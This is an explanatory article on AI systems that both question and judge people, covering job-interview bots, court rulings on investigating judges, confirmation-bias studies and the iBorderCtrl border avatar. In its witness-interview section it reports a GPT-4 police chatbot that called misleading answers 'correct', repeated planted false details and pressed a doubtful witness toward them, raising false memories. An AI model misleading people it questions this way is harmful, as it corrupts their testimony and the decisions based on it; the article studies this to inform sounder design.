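# Conflicts of role when one AI system both questions a person and judges them

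## Why asking and judging interfere with each other

Some AI systems question a person and then assess them from the answers. Employers use them to screen job applicants, and developers have built similar systems for oral examinations, medical intake, witness interviews and border checks. The newer ones run on a large language model (LLM), an AI model that is trained on text and can hold a conversation and write assessments. Combining the two jobs creates a problem because the questions determine what evidence exists, and a belief the system forms while asking can influence its verdict.

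People are most likely to meet such a system when they apply for a job. Around 63% of US job-seekers have sat an AI interview, according to figures from the hiring platform Greenhouse reported in Burleigh's *Nearly 4 in 10 job candidates have bailed on a hiring round* (2026). The Vindicator's *Your next job interview could be with an AI bot* (2026) explains that companies typically use these interviews at the screening stage.

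Fast Company Middle East's *I was interviewed for a job by AI. Here's what it's like* describes a reporter's trial telephone interview for a customer service job with AI Anna, a system from the staffing firm PSG Global Solutions. When Anna asked about a time the reporter had explained something complex over the phone, the reporter talked about journalism in general. Anna asked for something closer to the role and accepted an example from a high-school job. Anna then asked about solving a customer's problem, but interrupted with praise and changed the subject when the reporter was halfway through a story about a literary conference. Afterwards the platform produced a transcript, a summary and a recommendation that the reporter was qualified but needed human follow-up. The reasons for the follow-up were a prison record, which the reporter had invented, and the answer that Anna had cut short.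 A PSG executive explained that Anna starts speaking after a set time and that the reporter talks slightly slower than average.

The recommendation took the interruption into account. Otherwise, the candidate would have gone forward with a thin answer on problem solving, and someone scoring only the answer could not have known whether the candidate had little to say or no time to say it.

### Terms

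The *questioner* is the person or part of a system that chooses and asks the questions. The *judge* is the person or part of a system that turns the answers into a score, diagnosis or decision. The *candidate* is the person being questioned and judged, such as an applicant, student, patient or traveller. *Role conflict* occurs when acting as questioner makes the judgement worse, or when expecting to judge makes the questioning worse. It is older than AI, and lawyers and psychologists have long studied it in judges who investigate and in people who ask questions to test a suspicion.

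Judges often score against a *rubric*, a written list of criteria and levels. *Beyond the Resumé* (Stuart, Kaneko and Baldwin, 2026) presents an open-source hiring interviewer whose rubric is a grid. Each row is a quality such as autonomy, each column is a level (low, medium or high), and each cell describes what a person at that level knows or does.

A *leading question* suggests an answer through its wording or assumes a fact not yet established. "How badly did the missed deadline hurt the team?" is leading if the candidate has not said that anyone missed a deadline. When *InterviewPlayground* (2026), a simulation environment for testing AI interviewers, had people rate interview excerpts for leading questions, unclear questions and several other qualities, the raters agreed only moderately.

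*Adaptive probing* means choosing each follow-up question based on the answers so far, as Anna did when she asked for a second example. It can cause *question leakage*, which means that a reader can learn something about the questioner's belief from the questions alone. For example, anyone who sees four follow-ups in a row about the same gap in a CV can guess what the questioner suspects. The candidate can guess it too, and a *strategic candidate*, who shapes answers to what they think the judge rewards, will use the hint.

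*Self-consistency pressure* is the pull to keep later answers or judgements in line with earlier ones, whatever the evidence. In an LLM, it arises because the software passes the model the whole conversation before each reply, including the model's own earlier replies. If the model wrote a provisional opinion after the person's second answer, that opinion is part of its input when it writes the final score.

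*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) shows how this goes wrong in ordinary chats. In one chat, a user asked for code that used one data-analysis method and later asked to switch to another. The model kept a setting that belonged to the first method, which caused a bug. When the researchers removed the model's earlier reply from the input, it wrote correct code. A common remedy in assessment is *blind judging*, judging without knowing something that should not count, such as the questioner's provisional opinion.

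### Errors in the evidence and errors in the judgement

A wrong score can come from either the questioning or the judging. An *evidence error* happens when the questioner asks the wrong question, asks a leading one, stops too early or leaves out a relevant topic. A *judgement error* happens when the answers contain what the judge needs but the judge overlooks or misreads it.

Su, Liu and Hu (2026), in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, measured how errors divide between asking and judging, though for a task other than hiring. An LLM interviewed 46 adults for about an hour each, with ten core questions and three to five adaptive follow-ups. The participants then answered 25 dilemmas with no correct answer, and another LLM tried to predict their choices from the transcripts. It made 453 wrong predictions on the 17 multiple-choice dilemmas. For each one, an auditing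 model searched the transcript for a passage that would have separated the person's choice from the alternatives. In 85% of cases it found none. In the other 15% the passage was there, but the predictor had missed it, failed to connect it with other passages or drawn the wrong inference.

The 85% should be read with caution because the auditor knew the right answers, and hindsight affects what looks like evidence. Su and colleagues therefore ran a second audit in which the auditor saw only the transcript and the question. This auditor found relevant material for 52% of the pairs of person and dilemma, most of it weak. When there was relevant material, it favoured the option the person had chosen only 35% of the time, whereas guessing the majority's answer would have been right 48% of the time. So the interviews often touched on the dilemmas but contained little that showed which option the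 person would choose. Job interviewers ask directly about the skills they rate, so evidence errors may well make up a smaller share of their errors.

Rescoring the transcript can reveal only errors in judging. Both scorers rely on the answers the questioner obtained, so if a topic never came up, both lack that information and can agree on a score that is wrong about the person.

*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) checked the AI interviewer of micro1, a recruitment platform, in this way. An outside developer, who did not know the AI's ratings, read 60 transcripts and decided whether each candidate had shown any skill in each of three web technologies. The developer agreed with the AI on 96.1% of the 180 ratings and was harsher in all seven disagreements. This is good evidence that the AI read the answers correctly.

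The developer's agreement is not evidence about the quality of the questions. In the same experiment, about 21% of the candidates who finished the interview had listed a required technology on their CV and then received the lowest rating for it, "Not Familiar". Aka and colleagues treat this as candidates overstating their skills. Much of it probably is, but an unclear or badly aimed question would produce the same rating, and the developer's agreement cannot show which explanation is right. Someone who reads the questions as well as the answers can catch a leading question or notice a missing topic. But an audit has to vary the questions too, because the transcript does not show how the candidate would have answered a better one.

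A judge can limit the damage by treating missing evidence differently from bad evidence. In *When AI Should Not Decide*, Alsayed (2026) had an LLM mark each criterion as positive, negative or insufficient, and let it defer a decision. In a test on 216 synthetic interview answers, the LLM made 200 decisions and deferred the rest. Nine decisions disagreed with the reference judgements, which were largely AI-made. Seven of the nine concerned answers written to omit necessary information, and in six of those the LLM had advanced the candidate. Misjudgement therefore seems more likely when evidence is missing, so a questioner's failure to get information can later look like the judge's mistake.

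### Unequal probing: an illustration

An evidence error can also arise when every question is fair and every answer is scored correctly. In a hypothetical example, two equally able candidates each have a 30% chance of showing a flaw on any probe, independently of the other probes. The questioner probes the first candidate once and the second four times.

| | Probed once | Probed four times |
|---|---|---|
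| Chance of at least one flaw | 0.30 | 1 − 0.7^4 = 0.76 |
| Expected number of flaws | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Expected flaws per probe | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Chance of at least one good answer | 0.70 | 1 − 0.3^4 = 0.99 |

If a judge probes one candidate once and an equally able candidate several times, a judge who only counts flaws penalises the second candidate, even after scoring every answer correctly. A judge who looks for at least one good answer favours the second candidate instead. Dividing flaws by probes makes the two equal on average, but a rate based on one probe can only be 0 or 1, so the first candidate's result is still much less certain.

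Independence is a strong assumption, since follow-ups on one topic tend to go well or badly together. If the four answers were always either all flawed or all sound, the chance of seeing at least one flaw would stay at 0.30. Real interviews presumably fall between these two cases.

The illustration becomes a case of role conflict if the questioner asked the extra probes because an early answer made it doubt the second candidate. Those probes turn up more flaws, which then seem to confirm the doubt. Some decision rules are especially vulnerable to this problem. For example, a stricter version of Alsayed's system rejects a candidate on a single verified piece of negative evidence. Alsayed applied it to written answers with no follow-ups, so unequal probing could not occur, but in a live interview the same rule would put whoever received more questions at a disadvantage.

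### The case for combining the roles

The main argument for combining the two roles is that a questioner who knows what the judge needs can ask for it. Stuart and colleagues tested this with LLMs playing 30 job applicants. The judge's ratings changed more during the interview when the interviewer had the rubric, which Stuart and colleagues take as a sign that interviewers with the rubric drew out more information. In a larger run with 180 simulated applicants, the judge's final ratings matched the correct one of six ability profiles 76.1% of the time, compared with 16.7% from the CV alone, which is no better than chance.

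Giving the interviewer the judge's current ratings as well as the rubric made little difference. This weakens the argument for a full merger, because the interviewer appears to benefit from seeing the rubric rather than the provisional verdict. Stuart and colleagues suggest that the interviewer could probably infer the judge's view from the conversation anyway. If so, the interviewer may still form a verdict when the judge's is hidden.

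*Equitable Evaluation via Elicitation* (2026) ties the roles together more closely. Its system learns one component that chooses the next question based on the transcript so far and another that estimates whether the person has the skill. The system is meant to keep differences in how people present themselves from biasing the estimate. Such a system might reasonably ask a modest candidate more questions than a boastful one, so unequal probing is not always a fault, provided the judge accounts for it.

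Combining the roles also lets a judge ask about a vague answer instead of guessing what it means. *Zara* (Yazdani, Mahajan and Ansari, 2025) describes micro1's interviewer, which adapts its questions and answers candidates' requests for clarification. The company's internal rating of its technical questions rose slightly, from 8.38 for the previous, less conversational version to 8.60, and Yazdani and colleagues credit part of the rise to these exchanges. Su and colleagues found no clear gain from adaptive follow-ups. Among 26 people who answered both kinds, predictions were right 40.2% of the time with adaptive follow-ups and 39.4% with four fixed ones, a difference well within chance.

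Aka and colleagues point out that firms have traditionally kept structured interviews for a few finalists because they are expensive, and that LLMs make them affordable in the first round. Ansari, Yazdani and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating Speech-to-Text × LLM × Text-to-Speech Combinations for AI Interview Systems* that Zara averaged about 1,500 interviews a day. Having a human expert judge each one would cancel much of the saving. Some of the burden has also moved to applicants. The interview that Aka and colleagues studied takes 30 to 40 minutes, and about three quarters of the people invited did not complete it.

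### Four arrangements

The simplest design uses one model in one conversation. *RoleFUZZER* (2026), a paper on how well LLMs keep to an assigned role, gives an example in which one set of instructions tells the model to ask behavioural questions, probe for specific examples and evaluate the responses against a standardised rubric. The instructions also forbid feedback on performance, including indirect hints about how the candidate is doing. This design is inexpensive to run and gives the judge the full context, but that context includes every suspicion the model has voiced.

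With *one model and a fresh context for judging*, the software starts a new conversation and gives the model the transcript and the rubric, without any private notes from the interview. Stuart and colleagues use a similar setup. GPT-5 is both interviewer and judge, with separate instructions for each role, but the judge they chose also receives its own previous ratings.

Huang and colleagues found that replacing all of a model's previous replies with one-sentence summaries often left its chat replies about as good. But a model judging an interview needs the questions, because a "yes" means nothing without the question it answers. Removing the questions to prevent leakage also hides how many probes each candidate received, which the judge needs to know to weigh a flaw.

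Using different models for the two roles guards against quirks that a single model would bring to both. Su and colleagues used a DeepSeek model to interview, GPT-5 to predict and Claude Opus 5.5 to audit. They chose an auditor from another family because LLM judges tend to favour their own family's output. However, a different model still reads the same questions, including any suspicion their wording reveals.

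The last arrangement is an *AI questioner with a human judge*, but the human can easily end up as the judge in name only. In the system that Aka and colleagues studied, recruiters received the AI's skill ratings with a link to the video and full transcript. They mostly did not use the link, so they were assessing the AI's judgement rather than the candidate's answers. A recruiter who does open the transcript can, like the outside developer, correct a misreading, but cannot find out how the candidate would have answered a question that Zara never asked.

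## Judges who investigate, and people who question to test a suspicion

Some legal systems have let the official who questions a suspect also help to decide the case, so courts faced role conflict long before AI developers did. *De Cubber v. Belgium* (1984), a case before the European Court of Human Rights, concerned Albert De Cubber, who was charged with forgery and other offences. In Belgium an investigating judge questions the accused, hears witnesses and collects evidence before the trial. A judge named Pilate did this in De Cubber's case, in an investigation that took more than two years and covered several hundred alleged offences by fifteen people. Pilate then sat as one of the three judges at the trial, which lasted two half-days and ended in prison sentences of five years and one year.

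De Cubber complained that the trial court was not impartial. The Belgian government replied that an investigating judge is independent, gathers evidence both for and against the suspect, and does not decide whether the case goes to trial. The European Court found this reasoning cogent and saw no sign that Pilate bore De Cubber any ill will. It still ruled unanimously against Belgium because it also applied an objective test, under which a judge must offer enough guarantees to exclude legitimate doubt about his impartiality, whatever he privately thinks.

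De Cubber had several reasons to doubt Pilate's impartiality. Pilate had ordered his detention and questioned him in a secret procedure, with no lawyers present. Pilate also knew the file in far more detail than the other two judges, so he might seem to have a special influence over them and to have already formed an opinion. The trial court might also have to rule on whether Pilate's investigative steps were lawful. Belgian law already barred investigating judges from sitting in appeal or assize courts on cases they had investigated, and the European Court thought similar considerations applied to lower courts.

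Belgium also pleaded a shortage of staff. Some courts had only six or seven judges in attendance, and their workload had more than doubled since 1970. The European Court answered that states must organise their courts so that they are impartial. It also rejected the argument that the later appeal had repaired the defect. The appeal court had shortened one sentence, but it had not treated the makeup of the bench as a reason to quash the original judgment.

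### Impressions that nobody else can test

The U.S. Supreme Court's *In re Murchison* (1955) concerned a Michigan law that let a judge act as a "one-man grand jury" and question witnesses in secret about suspected crimes. One such judge questioned Murchison, a Detroit policeman, about gambling and bribery, and concluded that Murchison was lying. Another witness, White, refused to answer without a lawyer. The judge charged both men with contempt, tried them in open court and convicted them.

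The Supreme Court reversed the convictions. It reasoned that a judge who brings a charge is part of the accusation and cannot be wholly disinterested in the result. It also thought that the judge's memory of the secret session would probably outweigh anything said at the open hearing. In White's case, the judge had relied on White's manner during the questioning, which he called insolent and defiant, while admitting that the record did not show it. White's lawyer had no effective way to cross-examine the judge about this, and no member of the public had been in the room to contradict the judge's account.

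Three justices dissented. They pointed out that nobody had alleged actual bias, that a transcript of the questioning existed, and that federal judges could already punish contempt committed in front of them in open court. They argued that if witnessing the offence gives a judge an interest in the outcome, it does so in open court too. The majority said little in reply, but the best answer is presumably that other people can see what happens in open court and dispute the judge's account.

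Twenty years later, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975) reached the opposite result. Wisconsin's medical examining board had held a closed hearing to investigate Duane Larkin, a doctor, and then accused him of practising under another name and splitting fees, among other things. The same board planned a second hearing to decide whether to suspend his licence temporarily, but a lower court blocked it. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the lower court was wrong to do so, because combining investigation and judgment does not by itself make a hearing unfair.

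Larkin and his lawyer could attend the investigative hearing, and the lawyer did, so they knew what the board had heard. The board was also going to base its decision on evidence presented at a new hearing, where Larkin could contest it. According to the board, an employee gathered the evidence and a state lawyer presented it, so the members had apparently not done the investigating themselves. In *Murchison*, by contrast, the judge had done the questioning himself, formed an impression that the defence could not test, and used it to convict.

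After the lower court's ruling, the Wisconsin board also began assigning each new case to one member for investigation and kept the other members out of that work. The Supreme Court did not require this change.

Larkin also argued that the board had already made up its mind, since it had formally found probable cause that he had broken the law. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that probable cause and a final finding are different questions, so the board could clear Larkin after a fuller hearing without admitting that it had been wrong earlier. The Court said that having someone review their own previous decision raised other problems. An AI interviewer can be in either situation. It has not yet judged the candidate when it notes that an answer needs a follow-up, but it has to overrule itself if it writes a provisional score and must later revise it.

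*Accusers as Adjudicators in Agency Enforcement Proceedings* explains that, largely because of this case, the accepted view for decades has been that a US federal agency may investigate, charge and judge without violating the constitutional guarantee of due process.

In *Withrow* the Court presumed that officials are honest and able to judge a case on its own facts, and it required Larkin to show that the risk of bias was too high. The European Court of Human Rights also presumed that Pilate was personally impartial, but then asked whether the accused could reasonably fear otherwise. There is no obvious reason to extend the presumption of honesty to software, and there is less need for it because software is easier to test. A court cannot repeat a trial with a different judge, but a developer can give an AI judge the same transcript with and without the questioner's notes and measure how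 far the scores move.

### Investigating a case and hearing it

The U.S. *Administrative Procedure Act* (5 U.S.C. § 554(d)) also separates these roles in formal federal agency hearings. An employee who investigates or prosecutes a case may not help decide that case or a factually related one, or advise on the decision. The employee may still take part as a witness or as counsel in public proceedings, where the other side can hear and respond.

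Under the section, the employee who presides while the evidence comes in must normally also make the initial or recommended decision. That employee may not consult anyone privately about a disputed fact or work under an investigator's supervision. The Act therefore makes hearing the evidence part of a decision-maker's job but disqualifies a decision-maker who pursues a suspicion. An AI interviewer does both when it listens to every answer and also follows up its own doubts.

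It is hard to keep investigating and judging separate when one person asks all the questions. In a 1950 deportation case, the U.S. Supreme Court considered hearings in which the presiding immigration inspector questioned the foreigner, cross-examined the foreigner's witnesses and presented the evidence for the charges. The inspector then wrote the proposed findings and order. The Court held that this arrangement went against the purpose of the Administrative Procedure Act.

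Section 554(d) does not apply to applications for initial licences, to proceedings about the rates, facilities or practices of public utilities and carriers, or to the agency itself and the members of the body that runs it. The last exception allows the heads of an agency to approve a charge and later rule on it. Section 554 as a whole excludes decisions that rest solely on inspections, tests or elections, and nearly all decisions about selecting employees. A federal agency that hired staff through AI interviews would therefore usually fall outside section 554, though newer AI laws might impose other duties.

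### How a hypothesis shapes the questions

In *Withrow* the Supreme Court called for a realistic view of human psychology but cited no experiments. Three years later, *Hypothesis-Testing Processes in Social Interaction* (Snyder and Swann, 1978) reported some relevant ones. Snyder and Swann asked female students at the University of Minnesota to choose questions that would test whether a stranger was an extravert or, for other students, whether the stranger was an introvert.

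Each student chose 12 questions from a list of 26. A panel of raters had already sorted the list into 11 questions that people would typically ask a known extravert, such as how to liven up a party, 10 that they would ask a known introvert, such as what the person dislikes about loud parties, and 5 neutral questions.

In the first experiment, with 58 students, those testing whether a stranger was an extravert chose more of the extravert questions, and those testing for introversion chose more of the introvert ones. It made no clear difference whether the hypothesis supposedly came from the stranger's personality test or had no connection with the stranger.

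Snyder and Swann then tried to weaken the habit. They told some of 30 students testing for extraversion that 23 of the 30 women in the stranger's sorority were extraverts, and told the rest that only 7 were. The students understood how this affected the odds that the stranger was an extravert, but both groups chose much the same questions. Snyder and Swann offered another 30 students a $25 prize for the most informative set of questions, but only two of them planned equal numbers of extravert and introvert questions.

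In one of Snyder and Swann's experiments, 40 pairs of students actually held the interviews. Twelve listeners heard only the answers and did not know what the interviewers were testing. They rated the people whose interviewers were testing for extraversion as more extraverted, confident, poised and energetic than the people in the other group. The other six ratings differed in the same direction but were not statistically significant. People were assigned to the two groups at random, so the groups should have been about equally outgoing, and the interviewers had no reason to think their hypothesis was true. The questioning made similar people sound different, which is an evidence error.

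The list may have caused much of the result. Many of its questions took a trait for granted, and the students could not write plainer ones. The psychologists Yaacov Trope and Miriam Bassok replied in 1982 with experiments in which some questions distinguished the two types better than others. People mostly preferred the questions that did this best, and whether a question matched the hypothesis mattered much less. Later work suggested that people who write their own questions often prefer informative ones too.

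Suppose that extraverts and introverts are equally common, and that 80% of extraverts and 20% of introverts would say yes if asked whether they enjoy meeting strangers. A yes then raises the probability that the person is an extravert from 50% to 80%, and a no lowers it to 20%. The question is about the suspected trait, but the answer can count against the suspicion as easily as for it. Now suppose the judge asks how the person would liven up a party, and 90% of both types can think of a way. Being able to answer should leave the probability at 50%. The question does harm if the judge takes the answer as a sign of extraversion anyway, as the listeners in Minnesota may have done.

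A questioner who asks mostly about a suspected weakness is not necessarily biased. An auditor who only counts such questions will accuse some good interviewers of bias. The auditor also needs to check whether a candidate without the weakness could have answered differently. This also applies to LLMs, in which researchers have measured confirmation bias directly.

### What a neutral listener hears

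Trope and Bassok's participants were testing for a personality trait, but Kassin, Goldstein and Savitsky (2003) studied suspicion of a crime in *Behavioral Confirmation in the Interrogation Room*. They paired 104 psychology students as interrogators and suspects. Half of the suspects were guilty of a mock theft, and the rest were innocent. Half of the interrogators believed that most suspects were guilty, and the rest believed that most were innocent. Each of the four combinations of guilt and belief had 13 pairs.

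The interrogators who expected guilt chose more questions that presumed it, used more interrogation techniques and pushed harder for a confession. They also tended to judge the suspect guilty. Kassin and colleagues report that the pressure was particularly strong when the suspect was innocent. In *On the Psychology of Confessions*, Kassin suggests that innocent suspects may attract confrontational questioning because they deny the accusation. An AI interviewer that adapts its questions to a person's answers could go wrong in the same way if it treats every denial as evasive, because it would then press hardest on people who have nothing to admit.

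Kassin and colleagues then played the recordings to 78 other students. Each student listened to four interrogations, one from each combination, and heard either the interrogator alone, the suspect alone or both. Although these listeners had taken no part in the questioning, they found the suspects more defensive, and somewhat more guilty, when the interrogator had expected guilt. Kassin and colleagues explain that the listeners attributed the suspects' behaviour to the suspects themselves and made too little allowance for the tactics that had provoked it. The effect on perceived guilt was modest, and its size could be quite different in real interviews, because a student in a mock theft has little to lose.

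Still, the experiment exposes a weakness in simply bringing in a separate judge. The listeners had made no accusation and had no earlier verdict to defend, but the interrogator's expectation influenced them through the recording. An LLM that judges a transcript in a fresh context is in much the same position.

A question can also influence a listener directly. Swann, Giuliano and Wegner (1982) argue in *Where Leading Questions Can Lead* that people who overhear a leading question may assume the questioner had grounds for asking it, and so treat the question itself as evidence about the person. Someone who hears a candidate asked "Why do you lose your temper at work?" may infer a history of outbursts before the candidate answers. Hiding the questions from the judge would prevent this inference, but it would not have helped in Snyder and Swann's experiment, where the listeners heard only the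 answers.

### Reading the file and being able to ask

In a German criminal trial, the presiding judge normally reads the investigators' file before questioning the defendant and the witnesses. The legal scholar Bernd Schünemann studied how this affects judges and found that those who had read the file before the hearing convicted more often than those who had not, according to Crimiscope, a Swiss criminology bulletin. The bulletin describes this as a sign of a primacy effect, in which the information people receive first affects how they interpret the rest.

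More convictions may not mean more wrongful ones, because a file can contain sound evidence that comes across badly at the hearing. *Perseverance in Courtroom Decisions* (Schunemann and Bandilla, 1989) discusses simulations that address error more directly, by looking at how people evaluate a witness's incriminating statement after cross-examination has shown it to be wrong or useless. The design would also suit an AI judge. A tester could write a transcript in which a candidate gives a damaging answer and later disproves it, then check whether it gets the same final score as a transcript without that answer.

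Such a test should vary the order of the evidence, because early information does not always have the most influence. Engel, Glöckner and Timme, in *Defendant Should Have the Last Word*, describe how people resolve conflicting evidence by making it fit together. A tentative first interpretation can bias how they see later evidence, but the last piece can also decide an unclear case.

Knowing the file also helps a judge see which points are still open and ask about them. In *Withrow* the Supreme Court pointed to Social Security hearings, in which one examiner both develops the facts and decides the disability claim. It had earlier upheld that system, remarking that accepting a general objection to combining the roles would invalidate too many procedures that worked well.

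The European Court saw a danger in Pilate having the same detailed knowledge, but he had acquired it in a secret investigation, without the defence present. When a judge asks a question at an open hearing, both sides hear the answer and can dispute it. An AI system could come close to this if one model interviewed the candidate and a separate judge could then ask a clarifying question, with both the question and the answer in a transcript that the candidate can read and correct.

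## AI officers: a witness interview experiment and a border avatar

A questioner can spoil evidence just by telling a witness that an answer was right. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, tested this with a chatbot acting as a police interviewer. One of the team, the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus, had shown decades earlier that a question's wording affects what witnesses report. People who had watched a film of a car accident estimated the cars' speed differently depending on whether the question used "hit", "bumped" or "collided". The chatbot experiment is an early result. It had 50 people in each of four groups and used GPT-4, which is now several generations old.

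The 200 participants watched a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security video of an armed robbery in a shop, then played Pac-Man for another two and a half minutes. Chan and colleagues randomly assigned them to four groups. One group met no interviewer. Another filled in a survey of 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which were misleading. The other two groups got the same questions from what the researchers introduced as an AI police chatbot. One of these groups had a scripted chatbot that moved on after each answer. The other had a generative chatbot, which also used GPT-4 to comment on the answers.

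After another short break, everyone answered 25 new questions about the video on a seven-point scale from "definitely no" to "definitely yes". Five of these were about details that the misleading questions had introduced. An answer on the "yes" side of the scale to any of those five counted as a false memory.

### How a false detail becomes a memory

One misleading question was whether there was a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot. The question presupposes the car, so a witness who types "yes" has confirmed only that there was a camera.

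In one exchange that Chan and colleagues reproduce, the generative chatbot answered such a "yes" with "Your answer is correct." It then repeated the sentence about the camera and the car as fact, added that the camera had probably filmed the robbers' vehicle, and praised the witness's attention to detail. An apparent police source had therefore confirmed that there was a car before the witness had to say whether the robbers came by car.

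The chatbot could also push a doubtful witness towards the false detail. One participant was unsure whether any robber had a tattoo, and none did. The chatbot replied that this did not match the records and that only a small percentage of people had noticed the tattoo. The participant later reported seeing one. These replies followed from the chatbot's instructions, which told GPT-4 to grade each answer. GPT-4 was to call an answer consistent with the evidence if it matched either the truth or the planted falsehood. If an answer contradicted what the instructions treated as fact, GPT-4 was to point this out, for example by saying that most people had answered differently.

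Anyone who tells a witness that an answer is correct has judged it while the witness still has questions to answer, so the case involves a role conflict as well as bad wording. A leading question on its own leaves the witness some room to rely on memory, but a verdict from someone who seems to have the case file suggests that the matter is settled. Similarly, a job candidate who is praised for one answer can infer what kind of answer the judge wants next.

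The damage is also harder to repair than most errors in evidence. If a job interviewer asks an unclear question, someone else can ask a better one the next day. But a witness who remembers a car because of a leading question will probably mention it to the next interviewer too, and a judge who reads only the second transcript won't see that question.

### What the experiment found

The percentages below are the average share of the five planted details that people accepted. The generative chatbot's 36.4% therefore means that people accepted 1.82 details on average, not that the chatbot misled 36.4% of people. Confidence is on a scale from 0 to 3.

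| | No interviewer | Survey | Scripted chatbot | Generative chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False memories, same day | 10.8% | 21.6% | 26.8% | 36.4% |
| False memories, one week later | 20.4% | 29.2% | 28.4% | 36.8% |
| Confidence in them, same day | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 1.02 |
| Confidence in them, one week later | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 1.12 |

On the first day, the survey, the scripted chatbot and the generative chatbot all produced more false memories than no questioning. The survey and the scripted chatbot did not differ significantly, so the chat format seems to have mattered little. The generative chatbot produced significantly more false memories than either. It asked the same questions as the scripted chatbot, so the extra false memories must have come from its comments.

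Those comments judged the answer, repeated the false detail and added to it, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of the three. Testing a chatbot that repeated the detail without saying "correct" would help separate them. Chan and colleagues cite earlier research on witness interviews in which confirming feedback increased false memories, so the judgment itself likely causes some of them. That research also means the effect is not unique to AI. The experiment had no human interviewer, so it cannot show whether a chatbot is worse than a police officer who gives the same feedback.

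A week later, 194 of the participants answered the final questions again. The false-memory figure for the generative chatbot group had hardly changed, which Chan and colleagues take as a sign that the memories the chatbot creates are stable. But the figure for people who had met no interviewer had almost doubled, and the generative group now differed significantly only from them. One possible reason for the increase is that the final questions also mentioned a car and a tattoo, so answering them the first time may have created some false memories.

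On the first day, all three questioned groups were more confident in their false memories than the group without an interviewer, but they did not differ significantly from each other. A week later, the generative group was more confident than both the scripted group and the group without an interviewer. However, every false memory scored at least 1 point for confidence, so an average below 1 must include zeros for cases with no false memory. A group with more false memories would therefore look more confident even if its members held each one no more firmly. Confidence in true memories was about the same in all four groups.

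People formed more false memories if they knew little about chatbots, knew more about AI in general, or were more interested in crime investigations. Age, gender and education had no significant effect, although Chan and colleagues had predicted that such factors would matter.

### Would an AI interviewer do this unprompted?

The experiment's main limit is that the researchers wrote the misleading questions and instructed the chatbot to endorse the false answers. The results therefore show what such feedback can do to a witness, but not how often an AI interviewer would give it without being told to. Chan and colleagues point to sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with their users, as a reason to expect it. But a sycophantic interviewer would probably have agreed with the witness who doubted the tattoo, whereas this one disagreed because of its instructions.

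Little direct evidence exists on whether AI interviewers ask leading questions without being told to, partly because careful designers instruct them not to. *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026), a preregistered study, used an LLM to interview people in German about migration policy. The LLM was instructed to stay neutral, take no position and ask follow-up questions without steering the person towards a preferred answer. Good behaviour under these instructions does not show how the same model would behave without them.

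A better design for answering this question comes from software development, where analysts interview people about what a new system should do. *Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation* (2025) compares follow-up questions from GPT-4o with those from human interviewers, first with minimal guidance and then with an instruction to avoid a common interviewer mistake. Researchers could run the same comparison on witness interviews, with leading questions as the mistake, to see how often a model generates them by default and how much a warning helps.

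### An avatar that questions travellers and scores them

The police chatbot graded individual answers but gave the witness no overall score. iBorderCtrl, a research project that received about €4.5 million from the EU, built a single system that both questioned and scored travellers. According to The Intercept's *We Tested Europe's New Lie Detector for Travelers* (2019), travellers logged on to a website before their trip, uploaded an image of a passport and answered questions from an avatar in a navy blue uniform. The avatar asked about topics such as citizenship and the purpose of the trip while the software analysed the traveller's face through the webcam.

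The traveller then received a QR code to show at the border. A guard scanned it, took fingerprints, compared the facial image with the passport and saw the traveller's truthfulness score out of 100. According to *AI-controlled checks to boost security* (2019), travellers the system flagged as low risk would face only a brief second check, and guards could examine the others more closely. The partners planned trials at four crossing points in Greece, Latvia and Hungary.

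A single component, the Automatic Deception Detection System, both questioned people and judged them. According to the project's own description, which the website Best Practice AI reprints, this component "performs, controls and assesses" the interview.

Its developers at Manchester Metropolitan University and two companies explain the scoring in a conference paper. As O’Shea, Crockett and colleagues (2018), in *Intelligent Deception Detection through Machine Based Interviewing*, describe it, the software tracks 38 features of the face and eyes, such as whether the left eye is half closed. The content of the answer does not enter the score. A neural network gives each second of video a value between −1 (truthful) and +1 (deceptive), and the score for a question is the average over its *n* usable seconds:

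D = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n

With the initial settings, the system classified an answer as truthful if its average was −0.05 or lower, deceptive if it was +0.05 or higher, and unknown if it was in between. The unknown band is narrow, so a small majority of seconds can decide the result. If the network rates 11 seconds of a 20-second answer +1 and the other 9 −1, the average is 2/20 = 0.10, and the system would classify the answer as deceptive.

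O'Shea and colleagues also planned for the avatar to change its attitude from one question to the next, depending on how deceptive the traveller had just seemed. They hoped the avatar's non-verbal cues would draw out richer responses. But its attitude would also reveal the system's provisional judgement to the traveller. An honest traveller whose blinking was mistaken for a sign of deception might face a sterner avatar, become more nervous and get a worse score on the next question. Later scores would then partly result from the first mistake while appearing to confirm it, much as human interrogators who expected guilt made suspects seem more defensive.

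It is unclear whether this feature reached travellers. The project's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, published on CORDIS, the EU's research website, says only that the avatar could match a traveller's gender and language.

### A test on 32 people

O’Shea and colleagues tested the scoring on 32 role-players, each of whom packed a suitcase. The 15 truthful ones kept their own identities and packed harmless holiday items. The 17 deceptive ones received false identities and carried a perfume box with a forbidden item inside, such as fake drugs, seeds or a test tube that supposedly held an infectious disease. Everyone answered the same 13 questions.

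The avatar in this test was a still picture with a neutral expression, and a person behind the scenes controlled when it asked each question. It asked every traveller whether opening the suitcase would confirm that their earlier answers were true, so this suspicious-sounding question revealed nothing about how the system had rated any of them. The reported accuracy therefore applies to a fixed interview and does not show how well an avatar would perform if it reacted when the system rated a traveller as suspicious.

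When O'Shea and colleagues divided the one-second samples at random into training and test sets, the best network classified about 96% of the test samples correctly. But both sets contained samples from the same people, and they acknowledge that the network had picked up some of those people's individual characteristics. They then trained it on 30 people and tested it on the remaining two, one truthful and one deceptive, and repeated this nine times with randomly chosen pairs. Accuracy fell to 75.55% for truthful people and 73.66% for deceptive ones.

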